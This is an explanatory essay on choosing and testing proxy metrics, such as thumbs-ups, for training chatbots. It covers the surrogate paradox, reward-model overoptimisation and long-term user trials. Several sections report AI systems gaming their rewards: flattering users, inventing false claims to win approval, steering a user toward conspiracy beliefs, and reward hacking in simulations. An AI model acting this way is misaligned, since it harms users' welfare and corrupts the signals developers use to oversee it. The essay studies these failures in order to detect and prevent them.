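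This is the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is correlated with better outcomes, yet makes outcomes worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the heart drugs as a notable example. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that a stronger correlation isn't a reliable safeguard, because it describes differences between people, while the developer needs to know what happens when the model changes.

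The paradox can also arise when a change affects different people differently. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a product change that makes loyal customers much more active but slightly puts off customers who were close to cancelling. Overall activity rises, but so do cancellations. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's users rate it 0.5 points higher after an update, with no change in their welfare, while the other 10% rate it 1 point lower and lose 2 points of welfare. The average rating rises by 0.35 points, but average welfare falls by 0.2 points.

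*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Under both versions, people with higher ratings must do better. The new version must shift ratings upwards across the whole range. At any given rating, the new version's users must do at least as well as the old version's. These conditions are easier to satisfy than Prentice's criterion because they allow the new version to have extra benefits that ratings miss, as long as it has no extra harms.

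The flattering model fails the last condition. Among users who give the same rating, average welfare is 1.2 points lower with the flattering model than with the old one. The flattery causes 0.5 points of this gap. The other 0.7 points arise because the flattering model's users would have rated the old model a point lower, and users who rate the old model lower tend to have harder problems. A developer can only discover this gap by measuring welfare under both models.

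### Combining several early measures

If one early measure misses some of a treatment's effects, several together may miss less. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measures into a single prediction of the later outcome. Their method uses one dataset from an experiment that recorded the treatment and the early measures but has not run long enough to record the outcome. A second dataset records the early measures and the later outcome for a group of people, but need not record which treatment they had. The researchers use the second dataset to learn how the early measures predict the outcome, then predict the outcome for everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for the treatment and control groups.

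For a chatbot, the early measures might be a user's rating and whether she has spoken to her sister within two weeks. Suppose that in past data each rating point goes with 0.2 extra points of later welfare, and having spoken goes with 1.5. An update raises the average rating by 0.5 but lowers the share of users who have spoken to the other person by 10 percentage points. The predicted effect on welfare is

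0.2 × 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.10 = −0.05.

The index predicts a small loss, although ratings alone would have suggested a gain.

The method relies on three assumptions. The first is that nothing but the treatment explains the difference between the treatment and control groups, which random assignment ensures. The second is Prentice's criterion, applied to the early measures as a set. The third, comparability, is that the early measures predict the outcome the same way in both sets of data. Comparability could fail if the past data came from an older chatbot whose users gave high ratings for different reasons.

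Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on benefits find work. In Riverside, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and followed them for nine years. The programme raised the average quarterly employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside the later Riverside data and tried to predict this figure from early records of employment, earnings and benefits. They used data on 13,725 people in three other places to estimate how such records relate to long-term employment. The table compares their predictions with those made by assuming that the early effect on employment would last.

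| Quarters of data used | Assuming the early effect lasts | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With a year and a half of data, the index's estimate was within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. Assuming the early effect would last gave an estimate nearly twice the true figure, because the programme's benefits faded.

Athey and colleagues also used the full data to test the assumptions. With only one quarter of early measures, being in the programme still predicted 5.2 extra points of employment, so Prentice's criterion failed. With six quarters, the remaining difference was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. Comparability failed even with six quarters, because people in Riverside did slightly worse than people elsewhere with the same early records. The prediction was still accurate, but nobody could have counted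 on that in advance. Without the assumption that Prentice's criterion held, the data were consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

GAIN was also a favourable case, because early employment is part of the outcome the index had to predict. A thumbs-up is not part of anyone's welfare in the same way, so a short welfare survey after two weeks would be a closer equivalent to early employment.

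Companies have had some success with the method. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that using a surrogate index to choose which customers to target increased 18-month revenue, whereas optimising for revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice.

### Learning from past A/B tests

Large technology companies can use their own experiments to test a proxy. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, though few last for months. Each long experiment measures a product change's early effect on a proxy and its later effect on the outcome. Analysts can regress the later effects on the early ones to see whether changes that raised the proxy also tended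 to raise the outcome. This is more useful than a correlation across users because every data point is a change to the product.

However, the simplest version of this regression is biased. If the treatment group in one test happens to contain keener users, both early clicks and later visits will be high, even if the change did nothing. Analysts can see the problem by shuffling the records of who got which version. Shuffling removes any real effects, but the chance differences in clicks and visits are still correlated.

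Correlated noise can make a proxy look much more closely related to the outcome than it is. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) simulates tests in which the true effects have a correlation of only 0.2. The noise has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects, so the measured effects have a correlation of about 0.53. One remedy is to split each test's users at random into two halves and take the early effect from one half and the later effect from the other, so that the two measurements share the true effect but not the noise. Analysts can also estimate the noise and subtract it, as Tripuraneni and colleagues do.

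A proxy also has to be sensitive enough to show an effect in an ordinary test. Tripuraneni and colleagues, who all worked at Google DeepMind or Google, combine accuracy and sensitivity in a single measure:

quality = *r* / √(1 + noise/signal).

Here *r* is the correlation between a change's true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. *Signal* is how much the true effects on the proxy vary from test to test, and *noise* is the error variance in measuring one of those effects. In this invented example, a two-week welfare survey tracks the outcome more closely than thumbs-ups do, but its measurements are much noisier.

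| Proxy | *r* | Noise/signal in a small test | Quality in a small test | Quality with ten times as many users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up rate | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Two-week welfare survey | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The thumbs-up rate is the better proxy in the small test, but the survey is better in the large one, so the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment as well as on how well the proxy tracks the outcome.

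Across 307 tests of a recommendation system, the best combination of three metrics that Tripuraneni and colleagues found had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single metric. If effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, a quality of 0.30 means that the measured effect on the proxy is in the same direction as the true long-term effect only about 60% of the time. Companies can improve on that rate by acting only on clear results.

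*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) describes a more encouraging case at Google. Among 70 metrics in over 300 experiments, those that detected more effects tended to track the outcome less well. The researchers looked for combinations of metrics that could not detect more effects without tracking the outcome less well, or the reverse. In more than 500 later experiments, their chosen proxy showed statistically significant effects 8.5 times as often as the outcome's short-term value did. When the long-term outcome had clearly moved, the proxy detected this 72% of the time, compared with 40% for the short-term value. The proxy never clearly moved in the opposite direction to the outcome in these experiments, though this happened in under 1% of cases in other analyses. But the outcome was daily active users in the last week of a 30-day test, so the results concern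 only predicting use a few weeks ahead.

More data can make a flawed proxy more dangerous. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) simulates changes that have no effect on the outcome. A company that judges them only by an imperfect proxy launches more of them as its tests get larger, because a larger test is more likely to detect their real effects on the proxy. Chou recommends a weighted average of the two measures that gives the outcome more weight as tests grow. For one programme at Netflix, where clicks were the proxy and plays the outcome, the best weight on plays was 48% with 5 million users in each group and about 90% with 25 million. Even so, using clicks alone gave better results than using plays alone at every size Netflix had tried.

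Most short tests seem to predict the direction of longer-term effects. Sigerson and colleagues report that in 200 tests at Netflix, launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. Participants agreed that reversals are rare and mostly involve changes to content quality, pricing or aggressive selling in games. Flattery may well resemble these exceptions more than a typical product change, since people can enjoy it at first and tire of it later.

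The record of long experiments probably also contains too few harmful changes, because companies stop tests that go badly. The outcomes in this research are measures such as retention and revenue. The methods would also work for welfare, but only if a company had measured it in many long experiments.

### A procedure for a chatbot team

Suppose a team wants to know whether it can use thumbs-ups to train a chatbot that gives personal advice, and has chosen users' welfare after three months as its target outcome. It should write down its plan, including what would count as failure, before it collects any data.

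The team should randomly assign each user to one version of the chatbot for all three months, because it can't separate the effects of different versions on one person's welfare. The versions should differ in ways that training might change, such as how clearly the chatbot explains things, how much it praises people and how often it asks about the other side of a quarrel. The team should also test the planned changes together, because each change in OpenAI's April 2025 update had looked beneficial on its own. Users need to give informed consent, particularly if one version might harm them, and the team needs a rule for stopping a version early, as the CAST researchers stopped two of their drugs.

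Users should complete a welfare survey before they start, so that the team can adjust for existing differences. The team then records thumbs-ups during conversations and repeats the survey at two weeks and three months. The survey should also ask about specific results, such as whether the sisters are speaking. Anderson and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes specific to the decision alongside general questionnaires. The three-month survey has to include people who have stopped using the chatbot, because otherwise a version that drove away its unhappiest users would look better than it was.

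The two-week survey may be the best proxy. Workshop participants found that an early measurement of the outcome itself is often hard to improve on.

The invented results below are differences from the current version, in standard deviations. About 20,000 people per version completed the final survey, so each welfare estimate has a margin of error of about 0.02.

| Version | Effect on thumbs-ups | Effect on welfare after three months |
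|---|---|---|
| Clearer explanations | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| More questions about the other person | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| More praise | +0.12 | −0.04 |

The last row should rule out thumbs-ups as a training reward for personal advice. Praise earned the most thumbs-ups and left people worse off, so training on thumbs-ups would probably have increased praise. The failure in the second row is less serious, because relying on thumbs-ups there would have deprived users of a benefit but not harmed them. The team could try subtracting a separate measure of praise from the thumbs-up score. But it would have chosen this new proxy after seeing the results, so it would need to test the proxy in a new experiment.

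An inconclusive result should not count as a pass. The team should decide in advance how large a loss of welfare it would tolerate, say 0.03, and accept the proxy only if the results rule out a larger loss in every version that raises the proxy. If a version raised thumbs-ups and had an estimated welfare effect of zero, a margin of error of 0.02 would be small enough to rule out such a loss. With 1,000 people per version, the margin would be about 0.09, which is too wide. A developer that can't run a large enough experiment could still use thumbs-ups to spot failures, but it would have no good grounds for training on them in this area.

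Averages can also hide harm to some users. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes research that estimates limits on how many people could be harmed despite good surrogate results. A simpler precaution is to name vulnerable groups in advance, such as people who were lonely at the start, and check the results for each. The samples for these groups will be smaller, so the team may have to recruit more people from them.

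Even a proxy that passes has been tested only on particular changes to a particular model. Sigerson and colleagues report that proxies for long-term outcomes generally work well only for the class of experiment they were learned from, so one learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to ranking. They also describe how a proxy can fail once a team starts trying to raise it. For example, if use after 7 days has predicted use after 60 days, a team could send everyone a notification every seventh day. Early use would rise, but it might no longer predict later use.

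A chatbot team should repeat the full experiment when it moves to a new underlying model, adds a feature such as memory or starts serving a different group of users. It should also repeat the experiment before training on a proxy that it has used only to compare finished versions, because training may raise the score in ways that none of the tested versions did. To account for gradual changes, Zito and colleagues refit their proxy every five or six months, and recommend keeping some users on a version without any of the changes that were launched because the proxy favoured them.

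Smaller updates need only a simpler check. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes one for scores that a language model gives to other models' answers. Researchers measure the true outcome for a small random sample, learn how the scores relate to it, and then check whether that relationship holds for each new model. A chatbot team could follow a random sample of users after every release and compare their welfare with the welfare predicted from their thumbs-ups. If welfare is clearly lower than predicted for one kind of conversation, the team should stop relying on thumbs-ups for that kind until it repeats the full experiment.

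## What happens to welfare as a proxy is pushed harder

A proxy that has passed a careful experiment can still fail once training pushes it far enough. *Overoptimisation* means raising a proxy past the point where the target outcome stops improving or starts to fall. It has several causes, which don't all have the same remedy.

### Selecting the highest score

Suppose a chatbot writes several answers to a question and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the answer's true value plus an error. The winner is probably better than average, but the reward model has probably also overrated it, since overrated answers are more likely to win. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this effect. If value and error are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, then

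expected value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance, or the square of the standard deviation. If value and error have the same spread, an answer that scores 3 is worth 1.5 on average. The table shows what happens as the reward model chooses from more answers, when both standard deviations are 1.

| Answers to choose from | Average winning score | Average true value of the winner |
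|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The score increasingly overstates the benefit as selection gets harder, but the true value keeps rising. A developer in this position would get less benefit than the score indicated, but selecting harder would do no harm.

This changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than on a bell curve. A very high score then most likely comes from a huge error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a result for errors that are independent of value and have much heavier tails. As the score an answer must reach rises without limit, the average value of the answers that reach it falls back to the average of all answers. Suppose value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors follow Student's *t*-distribution with three degrees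 of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve. The average value is then about 1.0 for answers that score 3, 0.4 for those that score 10, and 0.04 for those that score 100.

Developers usually try to limit such damage by penalising a chatbot for diverging from the model it started as. They measure the difference by *KL divergence*, which is zero if the new model gives every answer with the same probability as the old one, and grows as the new model favours answers the old one rarely gave. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when errors in the reward have heavy tails. A model could behave as before almost all the time but very occasionally produce a vastly overrated answer. Its average reward could then be enormous while its KL divergence stayed close to zero.

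Reward models so far don't seem to have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues used one open reward model to score 16,000 texts from a chatbot, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. When they searched for texts that would earn extreme scores, the scores they found were only modest. But light tails guarantee good results only if the errors are also independent of value. If a reward model makes large errors on middling answers and none on very good or very bad ones, the highest scores will go to middling answers, and selecting harder will not find the excellent ones.

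### Leaving out something that matters

A proxy that contains no errors can still fail if it leaves out part of what people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of features, such as the quality of a feed's posts and the well-being of its community. People want more of every feature, but resources are limited, and the proxy covers only some of the features.

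Their first theorem is that if optimising the proxy leads to a stable state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were above its minimum, the system could still raise the proxy by reducing that feature and using the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes.

Their second theorem assumes that, for any level of true value, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either unaffordable or below that level. (In mathematical terms, the set of affordable states at or above the level is *compact*.) Under this assumption, if an omitted feature can fall low enough, optimising the proxy eventually pushes true value below any level you choose. In their example of a content feed with four features, true value rose at first and then fell, whichever two features the designers put in the proxy.

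The philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first theorem but thinks the second is the wrong account of when proxies fail. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses an example with two features, *x* and *y*, neither of which can fall below zero. True value is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x*, and the limit on resources is

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a feature therefore takes twice as many resources as the one before. For a chatbot, *x* might be how reassured a user feels about a quarrel with her sister, and *y* how well the sisters get on. The best possible state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. The table shows one route the system could take from (3, 3) if it uses up the spare resources before it starts reducing *y*.

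| *x* (the proxy) | *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every step, but true value peaks early and ends well below where it started. By the end, the user gains almost no reassurance, and her relationship with her sister suffers badly.

From (2, 2), the system ends in the same place, but true value rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why only one of them ends badly. The theorem implies only that value would fall if *y* could go low enough, and here *y* can't go below zero. Neth also objects that compactness excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, although proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

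Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best possible state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum, in which case optimising the proxy never leads to the best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no state with *y* at zero has a value above 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2).

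Actual Balance is easier to apply than compactness, because a developer only has to rank states, not assign them numbers. The developer has to judge whether users already have something the proxy ignores, such as close friends, whose loss no gain on the proxy could make up for. Most people surely do. But the results concern where optimisation ends up, not how soon the decline begins or whether a real system could optimise that far.

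### How reward models behave under pressure

Gao and colleagues measured the decline in language models. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a chatbot against one of the smaller models and checked its answers with the gold model.

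They tried two methods. In *best-of-n* sampling, the chatbot writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, the gold score *R* followed these curves:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*).

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it turns into a loss. Both depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. With best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain from best-of-*n* peaks when choosing from about 150 answers and disappears at about 24 million.

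The researchers fitted the best-of-*n* curve to data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. Using a larger chatbot did not make overoptimisation noticeably worse. Simple noisy selection can't fully explain the results, because the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues think the main cause was that the chatbot moved towards answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length even when longer answers are no longer better.

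Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, so dropping the separate reward model does not avoid overoptimization.

The main recent addition concerns how much data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain from *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of *K*. It grows roughly as

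√min(log *M*, *K*).

The comparisons give information only about the answers they cover. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws increases. Once *K* exceeds roughly log *M*, moving further from the original chatbot can't be expected to help, because the data don't show which direction is better.

The test used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log *M* explained 99% of the variation in the peak gain, while a straight line in *M* explained 57%. If the gain were proportional to that square root, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%, and doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind is therefore an inefficient way to make a proxy safer to optimize harder.

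All these curves may understate the problem for welfare. Both Gao et al. and Aouad et al. used another model as the final judge, so their results show how far a reward model departs from the judge that labelled its data. If that judge rates flattery highly, the gold score can keep rising while users become worse off.

### Correlations that hold only for ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a more general account of why reasonable proxies fail. Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with the true goal in the behaviour they are used to seeing. In a traffic simulation, for instance, higher average speed normally means shorter journeys. But when some self-driving cars were trained to raise average speed, they blocked the motorway's slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars waiting to join it stood still. Total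 journey time was about 25 times worse than with cars that drove like people.

Slip roads full of stationary cars were so rare in ordinary driving that they hardly affected the correlation between the proxy and the true goal. The surrogate paradox can arise in the same way, when a treatment changes something that varied little in the original data. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore say that a system is *reward hacking* if it was trained on a proxy that correlated with the true goal under ordinary behaviour, but achieves less of that goal than ordinary behaviour did.

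They also prove a lower limit on the true gain. If *r* is the correlation under ordinary behaviour and both gains are in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √(1 − *r*²) × *u*).

Here *u*, the square root of the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the system's new behaviour departs from its old behaviour. It is zero if the behaviour is unchanged and rises steeply if the system often does things that used to be rare. Suppose *r* is 0.8. A proxy gain of 1.2 with *u* at 1.5 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.38. A larger proxy gain of 1.5 with *u* at 3 guarantees nothing, because the guaranteed minimum is below zero. The true result might still be good, but the old correlation is no longer a reason to expect it.

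Penalising unusual behaviour worked in their experiments. In one experiment on language models, again scored by a larger reward model, the original chatbot got 16.4. Training on the proxy without a penalty cut the score sharply, to 9.2, while training with the best penalty raised it slightly, to 16.9.

What the penalty applies to also matters. In a simulation of diabetes care, a system gave only slightly less insulin than usual at each step, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. Penalizing individual decisions that departed from normal practice did not improve on the original treatment, but penalizing unusual blood sugar levels did. A chatbot that becomes slightly more agreeable in each reply could have a similar effect over months, so developers need to check the state users end up in as well as the answers they get.

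### Changing the person who rates

Besides exploiting gaps in the proxy, a system can raise its score by changing the rater's standards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented user, Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the first conspiracy theory he sees and rates it −100, but it changes his views, and he rates each later one +100. The total is zero after two steps and +100 after three. A system trained to maximise Bob's total ratings over three or more steps will therefore convert him.

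This can happen without the system intending it, because training reinforces whatever leads to higher ratings later. Better reward models would not prevent this, because they would correctly predict that the new Bob will be pleased.

One response is to judge everything by Bob's original standards, but that can lock in views he would have outgrown. If someone starts therapy with unhealthy patterns of thought that he endorses, a chatbot that serves his initial preferences may keep encouraging those patterns. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the best policy. Training only on short-term ratings removes some incentives to influence people but can create others. These theoretical results, based on toy cases, show that the incentive exists but not how often chatbots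 act on it.

Simulated users provide some more evidence. *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, by Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, simulates a person whose loneliness drifts over time and for whom repeated short-term comfort adds to a hidden harm. A system trained on engagement learned to offer immediate relief without improving the person's underlying condition. The researchers built the harm into the simulation, so the result shows what training on engagement would do if comfort worked that way. Neth also cites research by Williams and colleagues (2025) on training language models with user feedback as an example of models becoming sycophantic and deceptive because users like it.

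### Competing for customers, votes and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models compete for an audience's approval. Two fairly small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about eight billion parameters, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In the variant shown below, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

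Another model, GPT-4o, compared the results with the original product descriptions, biographies and articles. The win rate in the table is how far above 50% the trained model scored against its untrained version. The last two columns show the share of texts that misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (percentage points) | False or misleading before training | After training |
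|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Truthfulness fell in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had told the models to stick to the facts. One trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The models also used more populist language in the election task and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in the social media task.

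The paper's summary reports these changes as relative increases, including a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. That figure is correct for Qwen, but it amounts to about three more false posts per hundred, and Llama's posts became more truthful. For sales and elections, the summary also pairs gains from one training run with harms from another, so the matched figures in the table are a better guide.

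The audience saw only the messages and had no way to check them. Truthfulness was therefore an omitted feature of the kind that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, and a model could sacrifice it without being penalized. In a small test, people preferred the trained Llama's sales text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), which suggests that the gains in approval were real. The test did not measure whether they would have minded the false claims. Training was only a single pass through about a thousand items per task, so the experiment also doesn't show whether more training would make the models much less truthful.

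### Warning signs

The clearest sign of overoptimisation during training is that the proxy keeps rising while separate judgements of the same answers get worse. To detect this, a team needs judges whose ratings are not used in training, and should have them compare each new version of the model with the original. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so detecting a smaller decline takes more comparisons. A widening gap between the proxy and the judges' scores does not show harm unless the judges' scores fall, because selecting answers with a noisy proxy widens the gap even when the answers are improving.

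The judges also need to be unlikely to share the proxy's mistakes. A second reward model trained on similar data may repeat the first one's errors, and people who enjoy flattery will overlook it just as users do when they give a flattering answer a thumbs-up. This is partly why the A/B test of OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o update did not reveal the update's excessive flattery. For advice about personal disputes, the judges could include people who have heard the other side. To detect whether a model has influenced users, the judges could compare each conversation with what the user said they wanted at the start.

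Unusual outputs are another sign. Laidlaw and colleagues' result suggests tracking how often the new version does things that the old one rarely did, such as writing very long answers or praising the user in the first sentence. Some changes will be improvements, but the more the new version's behavior differs from the old one's, the less the original evidence for the proxy applies.

The team should also check whether the gains come from only a few users. A rise of one percentage point in the thumbs-up rate could mean a one-point rise for everyone, or a 50-point rise for 2% of users and no change for the rest. The second pattern might come from a useful feature for a small group, such as better help with tax forms, or from a chatbot that has learned to tell people with delusions that they are right. To find out which, the team has to look at who the 2% are and read some of their conversations.

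### When stopping early helps

Stopping early works when welfare rises before it falls and the team can see the turning point in time. In Neth's example, a system starts at (2, 2) and leaves *y* alone until resources run out. The true value rises to 6, then falls to 4.25. Full optimisation beats doing nothing, but stopping at the peak is much better than either. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a similar result for much more capable systems. Under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective will tend to cause a catastrophe, while limiting its capabilities by the right amount avoids this and still produces valuable results.

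Penalising distance from the original model can have much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that a larger KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance, but made the score stop improving sooner. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. It suggests that developers who add a penalty still need to find the right stopping point. A straightforward way to look for it is to save several versions during training and have independent judges compare them.

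Correcting a proxy is difficult when the target outcome is welfare in three months' time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep a system working toward their goals by updating its proxy, but only if the system changes the world slowly enough for them to react. Suppose a company releases a new version every two weeks, and each one pushes the same proxy a little further. By the time three-month results show that one version made users worse off, the company will have released six more. It could release updates more slowly, or limit how far it pushes the proxy until the results arrive. Even then, welfare may fall for unrelated reasons, as Neth points out, so the company needs a holdout group for comparison.

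If pushing a proxy lowers welfare from the start, stopping training early reduces the harm but doesn't prevent it. In the invented experiment in the previous section, for example, every increase in praise makes people worse off, so even a short training run that increases praise does some harm.

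## Following users for weeks to see whether they are better off

Several research groups have followed chatbot users for days or weeks to find out whether they end up better off, which ratings can't show. In the best of these trials, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of the chatbot and ask them the same questions repeatedly to see whether an early benefit lasts. They also ask about life outside the chat, such as how lonely people feel and how much they see their friends.

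A comparison group shows what would have happened without the AI. In one British trial described below, about 6 to 8% of the people in each group developed notable symptoms of depression or anxiety, or got clearly worse, within three weeks. Without a comparison group, this would have looked like harm from the chatbot. A before-and-after survey can also miss a benefit. If students' mood usually falls during a term, an app that keeps it steady would seem to do nothing. So *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial of a well-being app for American students, looked for declines the app had prevented as well as improvements.

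### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

The most detailed evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which reports two trials with 3,534 British adults using the open model Llama 3.1. A language model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a *steering vector*, another list of numbers that they could add to the model's own to make it friendlier or subtract to make it colder. They used five settings, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (friendliest). At +1, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user, while at −1 it was formal and distant.

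The researchers steered the model instead of giving it written instructions to be friendly, because users can persuade a model to drop such instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than a quarter of a point for steered models.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional topics such as health and relationships, and the rest debated British policy. Half used a version that remembered earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

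After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, a month later, the difference had shrunk to 4 points because people found the friendly versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging than they had at first. A developer who compared them after only one conversation would have overestimated the lasting difference. People did not find the friendly versions more helpful.

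The most appealing setting was +0.5, and the friendliest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, and that models were becoming friendlier. Sycophancy also rose with friendliness in their tests, so the trials can't separate the appeal of warmth from that of flattery.

### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish *liking* an experience, the pleasure it gives, from *wanting* it, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a gambling addict may keep playing long after the pleasure has gone. The distinction matters for choosing a proxy because a thumbs-up is closer to a measure of liking, while a return rate is closer to a measure of wanting. A product's return rate may therefore rise even as people enjoy it less.

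Kirk and colleagues found signs of this. Each week they asked people how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. On a 100-point scale, sadness was 6 points higher with the friendly versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with friendlier ones. Much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Over the same month, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot. By the end, those who had used friendly versions were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

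People may exaggerate their feelings in a survey, so the researchers also let participants say goodbye to the chatbot before it shut down. This took extra time and earned no extra money, but 44% said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as among people who had only one session, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. On average, friendly versions did not get more goodbyes than cold ones.

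For 23% of participants, sadness at leaving the chatbot rose while liking for it fell, a pattern Kirk and colleagues describe as a signal of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. "Dependency" is a strong word for this, because the researchers looked only at the direction of each change. Someone who liked the chatbot slightly less and was slightly sadder to leave it would count. But the researchers assigned the versions at random, so the difference between the friendly and cold versions is some evidence that friendliness makes the pattern more common.

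None of this made people measurably better off. The researchers used standard questionnaires to score emotional health (mood, anxiety and depression) and social health (loneliness and contact with others). After four weeks, emotional health was the same with friendly and cold versions, with a margin of error of 0.05 SD. That rules out an effect as large as the 0.06 SD improvement in emotional state from leaving Facebook for six weeks. Social health was 0.04 SD better with the friendly versions, which could easily be chance. People felt a little better straight after a friendly chat, but this effect shrank over the month.

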